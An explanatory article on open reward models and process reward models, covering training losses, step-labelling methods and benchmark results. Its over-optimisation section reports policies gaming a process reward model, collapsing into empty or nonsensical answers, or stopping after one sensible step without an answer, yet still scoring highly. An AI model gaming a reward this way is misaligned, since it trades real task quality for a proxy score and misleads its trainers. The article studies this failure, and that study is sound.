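# Openly released reward models and process reward models

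## What a reward model is and what an open release contains

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's output. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers use these scores mainly to train other language models to produce responses that score well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A process reward model scores each step of a written chain of reasoning instead of the whole response.

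Developers of commercial chatbots have used reward models since the early 2020s and mostly kept them private. Since 2022, universities, nonprofit institutes and companies have also published reward models that anyone can download, and dozens are now available. A research group can use one to train a policy without paying for its own human judgements. Publishers usually advertise their models by benchmark score, but researchers disagree about how far to trust those scores and whether a high score predicts a better policy after training.

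### Why a learned score

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing a maths result with the known solution or running generated code against tests. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that no such check exists for creative writing, open-ended questions or complicated tasks with several acceptable outcomes. People can judge these, but not at the pace of training, because even a modest run produces more text than a team of annotators could read. For example, one set-up in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) has 532 rounds, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt, or about 272,000 responses.

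Developers build reward models because they can collect only a limited number of judgements. They train a model to reproduce some thousands of judgements, then use it to score every new response. The score is still a proxy for a judgement, as Yang and colleagues stress, and many of the problems with reward models come from the gap between the two.

### From preference pairs to a number

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The mark may come from a person, an automatic check or another language model.

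The reward model starts as an ordinary language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token. The final layer normally turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a linear one, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results to give a single number. Each vector reflects only the text up to its token, so developers use the number from the last token, whose vector covers the whole response. In Llama 3.1 8B, a common starting point from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries, so the new layer is tiny compared with the model's other eight billion weights. Training usually adjusts all the weights together. A model of this kind, which outputs a number without written reasoning, is called a scalar reward model.

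A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the preference marks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark paper from the Allen Institute for AI, give the standard version. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response, the probability that the chosen one wins is

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

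and the training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_r-r_c}\right)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, the preference probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down. The push is strongest for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

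The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so a score of 2.0 means little by itself. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, and scales differ between reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore converted scores into ranks within each prompt before comparing the preferences of several reward models. A small gap between two scores can mean that the responses are equally good or that annotators disagreed sharply about them, and the gap alone does not show which.

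### Other designs

Some developers train on ratings instead of pairs. Annotators grade each response on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and the model learns to predict the grades by regression, usually minimising the squared error. Ratings show how good each response is as well as which of two is better, and users can choose how much weight to give each attribute. The method depends on annotators using the scale in the same way.

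A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, divides these models into probability-based and critique-based types. In the probability-based version described in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), the prompt asks whether a response is good, and the probability of the token "Yes" serves as the reward. A critique-based model writes an assessment that ends in a grade or a ranking, and later work trains models specifically for this. Readers can inspect the assessment, but the model has to generate one for every judgement. Grades can also be coarse. When Malik and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several candidates the same grade.

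According to the survey, generative reward models generalise better to unfamiliar data. In mid-2025, Malik and colleagues found no large advantage for judges without special training. The best of these judges, a Gemini model from Google, finished half a point ahead of the best model that outputs scores directly.

An outcome reward model scores a whole solution or its final answer, whereas a process reward model gives a score at the end of each step. The step labels for training come from people or from automatic estimates. To rank whole solutions, a user has to combine the step scores into one number, and the rule used can change which solution ranks first. The following invented scores show how.

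| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten steps at 0.9 each | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.3, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

A ranks highest when solutions are compared by their lowest step score, B when they are compared by the product of their step scores, and C when only the last step's score is used. Multiplying the scores lowers A's result because A has more steps, and using only the last score leaves out C's doubtful opening.

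The right rule for combining step scores depends on what they measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that the product and the minimum suit scores that estimate whether each step is correct. A Monte Carlo step label measures how often sampled continuations from that step reach the correct answer, so the last estimate already accounts for the earlier steps. If the estimate is 0.8 after each of three steps, the chance of success is still 0.8, and multiplying the three to get 0.51 counts the same doubt three times. In the Qwen team's tests, using only the last step's score worked clearly better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for models trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. The team added that ranking by the last step departs from the purpose of a process reward model.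 When it compared its own models with rivals, it used the product for all of them, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels. This may have understated the performance of some rivals.

Researchers still combine step scores in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models trained as correct-or-incorrect classifiers and the minimum for models with real-valued scores. The choice sometimes makes little difference. For the model in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, switching between the last step's score and the product changed average maths accuracy by at most one point across four policies. Anyone who downloads a process reward model still needs to know which rule its developers intended.

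### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. This takes N times as much generation per answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's scores to update the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline predicted by a second network, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the first response becomes more likely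 and the last becomes less likely.

Developers also use reward models to select training data. In rejection sampling, they sample many responses to each prompt, rank them by score and keep the best for a further round of supervised fine-tuning. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model are more reliable for ranking responses to the same prompt than for applying a single cut-off across many prompts, because the training loss doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

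Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without using a separate reward model during training. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A reward model can still supply the pairs, for instance by marking the highest-scoring of several samples as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The trained policy is also an implicit reward model, since the change in a response's probability can serve as its score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes this implicit version as poorer than the linear-layer design, even though the two can share the same data, loss and starting model and differ only in how they compute the reward.

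### When the score rises and the quality falls

All of these methods search for high-scoring responses, including ones the reward model scores too highly by mistake. The result is reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but training moves the policy towards text unlike anything in that set, where the scores are less reliable. In best-of-N sampling, the risk grows with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad response with a mistakenly high score. Reinforcement learning can over-optimise much further because each update builds on the last.

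*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports an extreme case, in which a policy, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on maths problems with a process reward model as the only source of reward. When the reward model had learned from human step labels, the policy collapsed around the 30th round into empty or nonsensical responses, which the reward model scored highly. With a second reward model, trained on the same solutions without the labels, the policy collapsed around the 100th round in a different way. One sensible step was enough for a high reward. Asked for the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, the policy correctly split the equation into two cases and stopped without giving an answer.

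The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. These runs included this penalty, with a small coefficient of 0.001, but still collapsed. When the first version failed, response length dropped suddenly and KL divergence jumped. For runs that collapsed, the reported accuracies come from the last checkpoint saved before the collapse. Good results after training can therefore depend on someone noticing the failure and stopping in time, as well as on the reward model.

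### Three degrees of release

Developers describe different packages as open. The smallest contains only the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. With these, an outsider can run the model on any prompt, measure it on a new benchmark and use it to train a policy. Malik and colleagues ran a large group of published reward models on their new benchmark and compared the scores with those on the original RewardBench, a test from 2024. The two sets of scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They read this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older test, but the outside models also varied more in design, which could explain the difference. Outsiders can't determine the cause from the weights alone, and they can't search the training set for benchmark prompts unless it is released.

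When a release includes both weights and data, outsiders can check for contamination, meaning overlap between the training set and the benchmark, and can look for mislabelled or lopsided examples in the training pairs. They can also train new models on the same pairs. Malik and colleagues did this with about 270,000 pairs from the Allen Institute's Tulu project and about 80,000 that the Chinese company Skywork had selected from existing datasets. Among the reward models they built from the same Tulu model, the best one trained on the Tulu pairs scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on detecting off-topic answers, while the best one trained on the Skywork pairs scored 62.9 and 93.7. If the data were closed, outsiders could see that the two models had different strengths but could not trace the differences to the training pairs.

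A complete release also includes the training script and its settings. With these, others can repeat the original run and change one thing at a time to see how much of a score comes from the data and how much from tuning or luck. Malik and colleagues used the Allen Institute's public training library to train 120 reward models with different starting models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. Many developers made only one pass because they feared overfitting, but eight of the 18 best models in the experiment were trained with two. As a control, the team also swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the Tulu data, and the resulting models scored poorly.

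Even a release with all three parts can depend on closed models and data. GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model, judged the Tulu pairs, so outsiders can read the labels but cannot examine the model that produced them. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 but not its training text. That text may include benchmark material, which a search of the preference pairs used to train a Llama-based reward model would not find.

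## 2022 to 2023: The first public reward models

By the end of 2022, anyone could download the kind of data used to train a reward model. OpenAI had published human comparisons of text summaries and of long answers to questions, and Anthropic had published comparisons of chatbot replies. The companies still kept their own reward models private, so volunteers and university groups used these public comparisons to train new ones, starting from language models that were small even then.

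### OpenAssistant's rankers

One of the earliest public reward models was OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023). OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, uploaded the model in January 2023 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It is a scalar reward model with about 435 million weights, built on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large. DeBERTa is an encoder, a type of language model that reads a whole text to classify or score it and does not generate text. OpenAssistant released an updated version, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), on 1 February.

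The volunteers trained the January model on OpenAI's two datasets and a third with machine-written responses, and added Anthropic's comparisons for the February model. The model card, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists accuracy on a held-out part of each dataset. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

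| Held-out pairs from | January model | February model |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI, answers to questions) | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| OpenAI summaries | 72.2 | 71.5 |
| Synthetic responses | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Anthropic chatbot replies | 55.6 | 69.3 |

The near-perfect score on synthetic responses is the least informative, because all five models on the card, including a much smaller DeBERTa, scored above 99.7% on them. OpenAssistant suspected that some surface pattern revealed which responses were the chosen ones. The February model averages 75.5% over the four datasets but only 67.4% without the synthetic one. It got almost four in ten WebGPT pairs wrong, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model judged badly or the human labels were inconsistent.

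Adding Anthropic's comparisons raised accuracy on Anthropic's held-out pairs by almost 14 points and changed the other three scores by less than one point. The January model, trained on other people's judgements of other kinds of text, had scored little better than chance on Anthropic's pairs.

### Votes from Reddit

In February 2023, Stanford NLP released *SteamSHP-flan-t5-large*, which used Reddit votes as a cheaper source of human judgement. Its main dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), pairs comments on the same post and uses their votes to determine which one people preferred. The posts come from 18 communities on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. The developers also used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

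Stanford NLP found that training on fewer pairs with a clearer signal worked better than training on all of them. The team kept only SHP pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other, and at most five pairs per post. The team also had trouble with examples longer than the model's 512-token limit. It trained on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples.

SteamSHP reads a post with two responses and picks one by writing "A" or "B". To score a single response, a user leaves response B empty and takes the probability of the token "A" as the score. Although these scores are nearly always between 0.8 and 1.0, using them to compare two responses lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. The model has 780 million weights and averaged 72.0% accuracy on its developers' test data. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL*, with 3 billion weights, averaged 72.8%. Both averages exclude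 about a tenth of the test examples, which were too long.

### Reading two responses together

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, argued for comparing responses side by side, because good chatbots often give answers that differ only slightly and even people find it hard to grade one without seeing the other. Their model, PairRanker, takes the prompt and both responses as a single input, so its attention layers can relate a phrase in one response to the matching phrase in the other. The order of the responses can affect the result, so the team shuffled it during training.

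The experiment was a form of best-of-N. For each prompt, PairRanker picked one of 11 responses, each from a different open chatbot. ChatGPT ranked the responses, with 1 as the best rank.

| Method of choosing | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.14 |
| Always the best single chatbot | 3.90 |
| SummaReranker (scores responses separately) | 3.66 |
| SimCLS (scores responses separately) | 3.50 |
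| PairRanker | 3.20 |

A ranker that scored responses separately achieved more than half of the improvement over the best chatbot. Reading responses in pairs added the remaining 0.30, but comparing 11 responses with one another in both orders takes 110 runs of the model instead of 11. Jiang and colleagues also offered a procedure that keeps the winner of each comparison and needs only ten comparisons. They could not afford a large human evaluation, so the ranks reflect ChatGPT's judgments.

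LLM-Blender's *PairRM*, released in November 2023, kept PairRanker's joint design but learned from six preference datasets rather than from an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. It accepts prompts of up to 1,224 tokens, up from 128. LLM-Blender includes a function for best-of-N sampling with PairRM and another that compares two responses, which developers can use to label pairs for DPO.

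### GPT-4 as annotator

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with OpenAI's GPT-4. They collected about 64,000 prompts and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave it all four responses at once, along with written grading standards, and required a reason for each rating. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes rated its own responses. The ratings produced about 340,000 preference pairs.

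Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM, a scalar reward model based on Meta's Llama 2 13B, on the averaged ratings and three public datasets of human preferences. When they trained another version on a single overall grade for each response, which GPT-4 had given without seeing the alternatives, accuracy on WebGPT fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. The averaged ratings used both separate criteria and a side-by-side view of the responses, and the experiment doesn't show which one helped. The team also used UltraRM for best-of-N sampling and PPO with their own chatbot, UltraLM, and reported large gains on chat benchmarks from both.

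Berkeley-Nest's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* (2023) is a scalar reward model that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in November. They trained it on GPT-4's rankings of several responses to each prompt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the dataset, Nectar, contained 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million pairwise comparisons, or about 21 comparisons per prompt, which is the number of pairs among seven responses.

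A ranking can be split into pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss, but the Starling team fitted each ranking as a whole. The usual formula for this treats a ranking as a series of choices, with the best response chosen from all of them, the next best from those left, and so on. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ listed from best to worst,

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k}+e^{r_{k+1}}+\dots+e^{r_K}}$$

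With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has probability 0.67 and the second 0.73, which gives the whole order a probability of 0.49. With only two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

The Starling team, Zhu, Frick and colleagues, also used this reward model to train and release a policy, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. It was an early test of reinforcement learning with an open reward model. The team started from OpenChat 3.5, an open chatbot. After training, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.81 to 8.09 out of 10. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a chatbot's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, rose from 88.5% to 92.0%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly from 64.3% to 63.9%.

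GPT-4 both ranked the training data and graded MT-Bench, so the policy may have improved mainly at producing responses that GPT-4 rates highly. Zhu, Frick and colleagues later released *Starling-RM-34B*, a larger reward model based on Yi-34B-Chat, and warned in its model card that it probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including one for longer responses.

### Pairs with a known right answer

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) built part of their data from mathematics, programming and logic problems with known solutions. Each of the 220,000 pairs in this dataset, UltraInteract, contains a correct and an incorrect attempt, so no person or language model has to judge which is preferable. After a wrong attempt, the solver received the output of its code and a critique from GPT-4 and tried again, for up to five turns. Each turn could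 yield a new pair.

The team first used these pairs for DPO, and the policy got worse. Its accuracy on LeetCode programming problems dropped from 20.0% to 8.3%. In their analysis, good reasoning went with high rewards for the chosen solutions, whereas DPO, like the Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on the gap between chosen and rejected. For their reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, they therefore added two terms that push the chosen score above zero and the rejected score below it:

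$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_r-r_c}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{-r_c}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{\,r_r}\right)$$

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give a total loss of 1.75. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same gap, and therefore the same Bradley-Terry loss of 0.31, but their total loss is 1.26. The added terms applied only to UltraInteract pairs. Yuan and colleagues also trained Eurus-RM-7B on UltraFeedback and a small safety dataset, using the Bradley-Terry loss alone. They reported that the model agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did on two sets of chatbot comparisons, Auto-J and MT-Bench.

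### Why the scores could not be compared

Developers mostly reported accuracy on held-out parts of their own datasets or on tests they chose. Accuracies of 72% for SteamSHP and 71% for UltraRM therefore do not show which model is better. Cui and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons and found the following accuracies.

| Test pairs | OpenAssistant, February model | SteamSHP-XL | UltraRM, GPT-4 ratings only | UltraRM, with human data |
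|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 67.6 | 55.4 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 71.8 | 48.4 | 66.8 | 74.0 |
| SHP | 53.9 | 51.6 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| WebGPT | not tested | 62.6 | 65.1 | 65.2 |

OpenAssistant's model came close to its published accuracy on the two kinds of data it had trained on, but did little better than chance on Reddit comments. Adding human data to UltraRM's training mix raised its accuracy by four to seven points on the three datasets that supplied the data, but by only 0.1 points on WebGPT, which neither version had trained on. Most of the full mix's advantage came from training on data from the same datasets as the tests. The version trained only on GPT-4's ratings is better evidence of UltraFeedback's value, because it predicted human preferences well without training on any of these datasets.

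SteamSHP-XL's results are harder to explain. It scored 51.6% on SHP, its main dataset, compared with 72.8% on its developers' version of the test. A different selection of pairs, another way of shortening long posts or a slightly different prompt format could each have caused a large drop. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, one open model's accuracy on the same data also varied from 42.9% to 48.0% depending on the batch size, the number of texts processed together.

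Neutral tests were also hard to find because developers trained on one another's test data. Zhu and colleagues measured Starling's agreement with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots. PairRM had been trained on a dataset of the same name. Cui and colleagues left the WebGPT result for OpenAssistant's model blank because that model had been trained on WebGPT.

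The ranking of two reward models can reverse when the test data comes from the dataset one of them was trained on. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a small model from 2026, was trained on UltraFeedback and scored 70.3% on held-out pairs from it, against 60.1% for OpenAssistant's February model. On RewardBench 2, where the task is usually to pick the best of four responses, EvalForge's model scored 25.3, about the level of guessing, and OpenAssistant's scored 32.0.

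RewardBench, the first common benchmark for reward models, appeared in 2024. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 24 earlier scalar models, including Starling-RM-34B and Eurus-RM-7B, on seven such benchmarks. Starling averaged 64.2 and Eurus 64.9, and only one model averaged lower than both. The best, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 73.8. Eurus is about a fifth of Starling's size, and its clearest lead over Starling was on RewardBench 2, where it scored 58.1 against 45.5.

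Starling still had the highest score of all 24 models on one of the seven benchmarks, RMB, with 72.0 against 70.5 for INF-ORM. That result may partly reflect the same GPT-4 preferences in both datasets, since GPT-4 ranked the responses Starling was trained on and also rated the responses in RMB, with people checking the RMB data.

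## 2022 to 2024: Labelling reasoning steps by hand and by machine

Checking final answers, as in UltraInteract, doesn't show which step caused a wrong solution to fail, and it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. People wrote the first step labels for process reward models, and from late 2023 researchers also estimated labels by sampling from language models.

### Marking the first mistake

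*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of step labels and final-answer labels. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. All steps before the marked step counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations, the team had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

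The team then sampled 96 solutions to each test problem and compared ways of choosing one. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. With a reward model, the team used a weighted vote, which sums the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The second column below shows what percentage of the solutions with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

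| Method of choosing | Wrong final answer (%) | Right answer, wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Both reward models clearly beat voting, but the difference between them is small. The step error rates are also uncertain. The process reward model's rate is 0.5% if both raters had to agree on an error and 6.5% if one was enough. The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, but warned that this might not hold outside maths.

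The source of the reward mattered more when the team trained a policy. A policy trained directly on final-answer checks made errors in the steps of 12.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with 5.5% for one trained on the outcome reward model's scores. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The policy trained on final-answer checks wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got 12.

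### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and far more labels. It used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that are much harder than those in GSM8K. Annotators rated a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one way of solving the problem.

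One solution in the dataset is an attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps outline a plan to factor both numbers, and the annotator rated them neutral. The third step incorrectly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The annotator rated it negative and stopped there, after about four and a half minutes. OpenAI's process reward model had given the whole solution a score of 0.01.

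The full release contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without quality-control items and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels remain, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify for the main phase, annotators had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

OpenAI chose most of the solutions for labelling to catch its own reward model's errors. In each of ten rounds, the team sampled new solutions, ranked them with its latest process reward model and sent annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Each of these must have contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. The team then retrained the reward model on the new labels. Only 13% of the solutions from these rounds ended in a correct answer, although 74% of the labelled steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, labels were about 2.6 times as useful when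 the team chose convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones. Retraining the model that selected the solutions between rounds brought no further gain there, and the team could not explain why.

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Best-of-N with the process reward model solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew as N increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

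The two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome model's training set was about ten times as large. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. It labelled these with the large process reward model because human labels would have cost too much. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. According to Lightman and colleagues, DeepMind found so little difference between the two methods because a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels.

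OpenAI published the labels, the annotators' instructions and the scored test solutions, but not the reward model, which was a version of GPT-4. It also moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept 500 for testing, a subset that later papers call MATH500. Anyone who trains on PRM800K and then uses the full MATH test set is testing mostly on training problems.

### Monte Carlo step labels

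Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They defined a good step as one that can still lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they cut a solution off after it and gave the problem and the steps so far to a language model, which they called the completer. The completer wrote N different continuations, each ending in an answer $a_j$, and a program compared these with the known answer $a^*$. The step then received one of two labels:

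$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If three of eight continuations reach the known answer, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The procedure then repeats from the end of the next step. If all eight continuations from there fail, both labels are 0, and that step appears to contain the mistake.

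The reward model gives each step a score $r$ between 0 and 1 and learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

This loss is lowest when $r = y$, so in the example, training moves the score towards 0.375 with the soft label and towards 1 with the hard label. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because they could represent the labels as two tokens and use an ordinary language-model training program.

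The team sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of several models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The completer, an open maths model called Llemma-7B, generated eight continuations per step. After removing duplicates, the team had about 170,000 labelled solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. A ten-step solution takes about 80 continuations to label, which is slow but much cheaper than paying people to label it.

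To test the reward models, the team sampled 256 solutions per problem and scored each solution by its lowest step score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method of choosing | Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | Llama 2 70B, MATH500 | DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | DeepSeek 67B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 88.0 | 39.4 | 88.2 | 45.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 91.8 | 40.4 | 92.6 | 45.3 |
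| Math-Shepherd | 93.2 | 44.5 | 93.3 | 47.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, weighted vote | 92.4 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 48.1 |

Math-Shepherd beat the outcome reward model in all four columns, with larger gains on the harder problems. But its results were worse than majority voting when a small reward model scored a much larger model's solutions.

Wang and colleagues also used Math-Shepherd for PPO, with a reward after every step instead of only at the end. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with the outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so it gave more than half of the improvement without any step labels. The training also made Math-Shepherd less useful for choosing among Mistral's solutions. Before PPO, this method was more accurate than voting on MATH500 (37.3% against 35.1%), but afterwards it was less accurate (41.1% against 42.3%). The team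 concluded that the original reward model was not strong enough to supervise the improved policy.

Math-Shepherd's automatic labels also gave better results on MATH than PRM800K did, though not necessarily because they were more accurate. The dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models like those in the test, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

### Searching for the first error

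*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method from Google that uses binary search to find the first error in solutions with wrong final answers. The first error is enough to train a process reward model, and binary search finds it without testing every step, so the method needs less sampling.

Suppose that an eight-step solution goes wrong at step 7. The search first cuts it after step 4 and samples eight continuations. Two succeed, so the first four steps are presumed sound and the error must come later. The search then cuts after step 6 and samples eight more, of which four succeed. When it cuts after step 7, none succeed, so step 7 is the first error. This takes 24 continuations, whereas testing after each of the first seven steps would take 56. For $M$ steps and $k$ continuations per test,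 the number of continuations grows with $k \log M$ instead of $kM$.

OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations. Each failed one is another wrong solution with the same opening, so a new search can start from it. The solutions form a tree, and the algorithm has to decide which failure to examine next. For a continuation of $\ell$ tokens from a point with soft label $c$, part of its priority is

$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-c} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500}$$

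The search favours failed continuations from points where the model usually succeeds, much as OpenAI favoured convincing wrong solutions. For example, a failed 500-token continuation scores 0.83 if seven of the eight continuations from the same point succeeded, but only 0.49 if one did. A second term directs the search towards points it has rarely visited.

With the same amount of computation, the method produced 15 million labels, while testing every step produced 200,000. Binary search reduces the number of tests on a 16-step solution only about fourfold, so most of the 75-fold gain must come from reusing continuations. The team trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

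Luo and colleagues tested reward models trained on different step datasets by taking a weighted vote over 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem.

| Step labels | Gemini Pro (%) | Gemma 2 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| Math-Shepherd's method, rerun with Gemini | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 |

The abstract reports an improvement from 51% to 69.4% for Gemini Pro, but majority voting accounts for all but 2.2 points of that gain. With OmegaPRM, Gemini Pro solved nine more of the 500 problems than with PRM800K, and Gemma solved five more. The human and automatic labels in the two public datasets performed almost equally well in this comparison.

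The team used soft labels. In its test of step judgements, a reward model trained on soft labels was 70.1% accurate, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Wang and colleagues had found no substantial difference between the two kinds of label when reward models were used to choose whole solutions.

### When the label is wrong

A completer's success or failure after a step is imperfect evidence of whether the step is correct. The completer may still reach the right answer after a wrong step, by correcting the mistake or by luck, and it may fail every time after a correct step if the problem is hard.

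Hard labels, which mark a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, are especially sensitive to luck. If 5% of continuations from a wrong step reach the right answer, the chance that the step is labelled good is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% with four continuations and 34% with eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in practice, as their hard labels became less accurate when they sampled more than four continuations. Conversely, if a correct step leads to the right answer only 10% of the time, the chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is labelled bad is 0.9⁸ = 43%.

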